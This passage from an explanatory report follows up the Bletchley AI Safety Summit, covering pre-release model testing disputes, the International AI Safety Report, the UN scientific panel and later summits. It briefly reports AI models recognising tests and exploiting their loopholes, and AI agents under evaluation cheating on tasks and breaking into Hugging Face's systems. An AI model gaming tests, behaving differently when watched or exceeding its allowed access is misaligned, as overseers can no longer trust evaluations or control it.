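The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1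 only to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

The request affected more than one model. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get access to the new models. The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, earlier American reviews must have left the British enough time to run their own tests before release, because Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model they missed.

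Clifford had warned MPs that the companies might withdraw from the agreement. Instead, the US government, which had joined it, asked them to keep models from an ally's testers. Washington could find some support for this request in the Bletchley statement, which makes each government responsible for models developed in its own country. But the statement also has governments working together on testing, which is hard to reconcile with the request.

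The dispute was short. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again show Britain their models early, but they were not obliged to.

The British government was still relying on persuasion at the end of November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Budget had just put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

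In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The institute, by contrast, employs more than a hundred technical experts, but no British law requires a company to let them test a model before release. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary".

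### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The Bletchley statement calls for tests before and after models are "deployed", but doesn't define the word. Using a model for a company's own research could count as deployment. But Sunak described the agreement as covering models "before they are released", and Clifford's rule about access depends on the form the public will get, so it can't be applied to a model the public will not get. Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, was already a borderline case.

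This matters more now than it did in 2023, when Clifford's main concern was public release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. Burnham warned in November that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which could happen inside a company well before it had a product to test. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. So even a government with full access might find a danger that nobody knew how to remove.

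Newer rules deal with parts of this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers under the EU's AI Act, so a company selling in Europe cannot withdraw as it could from the Bletchley agreement. But the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and leaves much the same gap for models they use only internally. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Such a duty could cover a model that a company never releases, but it would apply only after an incident.

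## The scientific report and the summits that followed

Unlike the testing agreement, the scientific report had the support of every attending country, including China. Sunak had proposed it only a week earlier. He said the idea came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has summarised climate research for governments since 1988.

The UK government's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited the report to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without new research or policy recommendations. The report would appear before the next summit, and Britain would supply the secretariat. The statement lists 29 countries and the EU as supporters, one country more than the Declaration. The addition is Mexico.

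Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Britain had asked each country to nominate experts who did not have "big commercial interests". He expected most of the nominees to be academics. He thought this would let all the countries take part equally, since a country with no large AI company can still nominate a good scientist.

Clifford twice compared the report to the IPCC's work, and warned both times that the analogy was imperfect. It is imperfect because governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a full cycle of its reports takes five to seven years, while no government approves the text of the Bletchley report. This makes the Bletchley report quicker to produce and harder to water down, but a government does not accept any of the findings by nominating an expert.

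He also described a bigger role for the nominees than they turned out to have. He said the secretariat would "physically type the report" while the nominees supplied the expertise, but a separate team of specialists writes it. By the 2026 edition this team had more than 30 members, and the nominees gave "technical feedback only".

### Who recruited Yoshua Bengio

Clifford told MPs it was an achievement "for the UK to persuade Yoshua Bengio", a professor at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He did not say he had persuaded Bengio himself. As Emran Mian told the same hearing, the government already knew Bengio from the taskforce's advisory board. The science department then formally commissioned him. It is not clear from these accounts who asked him, so the credit belongs to the British team rather than to Clifford alone.

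Clifford did explain the choice. Bengio "saw the urgency" and was willing to commit to finishing something by the next summit.

### Would it be out of date on arrival?

Aaron Bell, the Conservative MP who had asked about China, wondered whether the report would be "instantly outdated", given how long 28 people take to agree on a text. Clifford answered that Britain had pulled off "a bit of a coup" by getting the next summit set for six months later rather than twelve. The report would then describe the science just before the next generation of models came out. He also said that one reason not to leave the job to the UN was that its processes traditionally take a long time.

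Bengio's team met the deadline, publishing the interim report in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The report involved representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The interim report recorded wide disagreement among experts about the pace of AI progress and the likelihood of extreme outcomes such as loss of control.

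The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, counts 96 experts, which the British government rounded up to 100. The OECD had joined the 30 countries, the EU and the UN on the advisory panel. This edition went beyond the Bletchley terms to cover bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It also supported Bell's point, because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, after the writers had finished, and Bengio had to add a note about the model's much better test results.

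A yearly report was evidently too slow, so the team published two shorter updates in autumn 2025. The first, in October, covered advances in capabilities. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, covered technical safeguards and how companies manage risk.

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that:

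- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier
- several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons
- criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks
- testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognised that they were in a test and exploited loopholes in it

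The fourth finding is a problem for the testing agreement, because tests can miss the abilities governments are looking for if a model behaves differently when tested.

The finding about programming tasks was bound to become outdated quickly. A UN report in July 2026 put the doubling time for the software tasks that AI agents can handle at roughly four to seven months. At that rate, a figure in an annual report is three to eight times too low by the time the next edition appears. The warning about testing has held up better. That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio later told the UN Security Council that the agents had been cheating on their assigned tasks.

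### Who still backs it

Greenberg wrote in *First International AI Safety Report Published Ahead of Summit* that the 2025 edition had a mandate from more than 30 countries, including France, China and the United States. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, and gave no public reason. Every other country on the November 2023 list, China and Britain included, nominated an expert for 2026, and New Zealand joined them.

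The report can continue without the US government's support. American academics helped write the 2026 edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers because most of them are American, no longer endorses the process. Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

In January 2025 the UK government said it would provide the report's secretariat only until countries agreed on "a suitable long-term international home". A year later, staff from the AI Security Institute and Mila were still running the secretariat.

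### The UN's own panel

The United Nations was the obvious home for the report, but in August 2025 the General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of a recommendation by the UN's own advisory body on AI, which already existed when the Bletchley summit took place. Singer wrote in 2024 that the planned panel would build on the British-funded report. The two accounts are compatible, since the advisory body could have supplied the mandate and the British report a working example. But Minkara's account makes it quite possible that the UN would have created a panel without Bletchley.

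On 12 February 2026, nine days after Bengio's second edition came out, the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Britain's representative urged the members to publish their working rules, including how they would handle disagreements. China's representative wanted them to concentrate on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

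The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven fields, from the economy to child safety, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It makes no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

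Bengio's team limited the 2026 edition of its report to risks at the frontier of AI, leaving subjects such as bias and privacy to broader assessments like the UN's. The two assessments still overlap on jobs, biological weapons and people's autonomy.

Clifford's worry about the UN's speed was justified. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report 32 months after Bletchley, by which time Bengio's other team had produced an interim report, two full editions and two updates. The panel has since moved faster. On 21 September 2026 it released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face about two months earlier. The brief names three conditions that were all present in the incident: AI agents with a goal their makers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed them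 to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable systems.

A brief written in response to an event is a better answer to Bell's objection than an early summit. The panel published an unedited version to get it out quickly.

### Seoul, Paris, New Delhi, Geneva

Clifford's largest claim was that Bletchley had put AI safety on the international agenda. When Bell asked whether the next two summits would also be about safety, Clifford said this was up to the hosts, but they had accepted the idea "on the basis of it being the AI safety summit". None of the later hosts kept the word "safety" in their summit's name.

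| Summit | Date | Place of safety | US signed? | UK signed? | China signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023 | Main subject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | One of three themes, with innovation and inclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Minor part of a broad agenda | No | No | Yes |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Secondary to access and development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
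| Geneva AI Summit | June 2027 | Part of "trustworthy" AI | Not yet held | Not yet held | Not yet held |

The South Korean summit came closest to what Clifford had described. The clear break came in Paris, where JD Vance, the American vice president, said that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who worked on Bengio's report, answered that countries should weigh its evidence on risks as they pursued the benefits, but he also thought the safety debate had drifted towards speculation. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement for a different reason, complaining that it did too little on national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

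All three countries and more than 80 others endorsed the closing declaration in New Delhi, but it contained no binding commitments. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible, had written in a foreword to Bengio's 2026 report that for India and the global south, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and fair access to computing power and data was essential. This addresses the dispute about AI takers that Clifford said Bletchley had left open.

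Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Switzerland wants developing countries to take part fully, and it wants closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations and that the budget for organising the summit is nearly 6 million francs.

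### Did safety stay on the agenda?

Outside the summit series, governments also lost interest in AI safety for a while. Lawfare describes the G7's tone on AI as moving from enthusiasm to safety concerns and back to prosperity. When G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, their talks on AI mostly covered children's safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all 193 member states. The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This result is poor evidence for Clifford's claim, because governments were the group he had set out to persuade.

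Safety returned to prominence that autumn. On 23 September Bengio told the UN Security Council that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The behaviour of AI agents that summer probably did more to revive attention to safety than anything governments had signed in 2023. Bletchley contributed less directly, by giving Bengio and his colleagues more than two years of practice at explaining such risks to governments before the incidents happened.

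Clifford's claim therefore holds for the year after Bletchley but not for 2025, and the revival in 2026 also had other causes.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain is now trying to put safety at the centre of a different forum, the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Andy Burnham promised at the UN in September to use the presidency to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

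On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office gave the plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The second and third aims would go beyond the Bletchley Declaration, which encouraged openness but did not call for incident reports or independent checks on how companies manage risk. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

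The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact. Hours before Burnham's speech in September, Donald Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in". China has a rival project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it.
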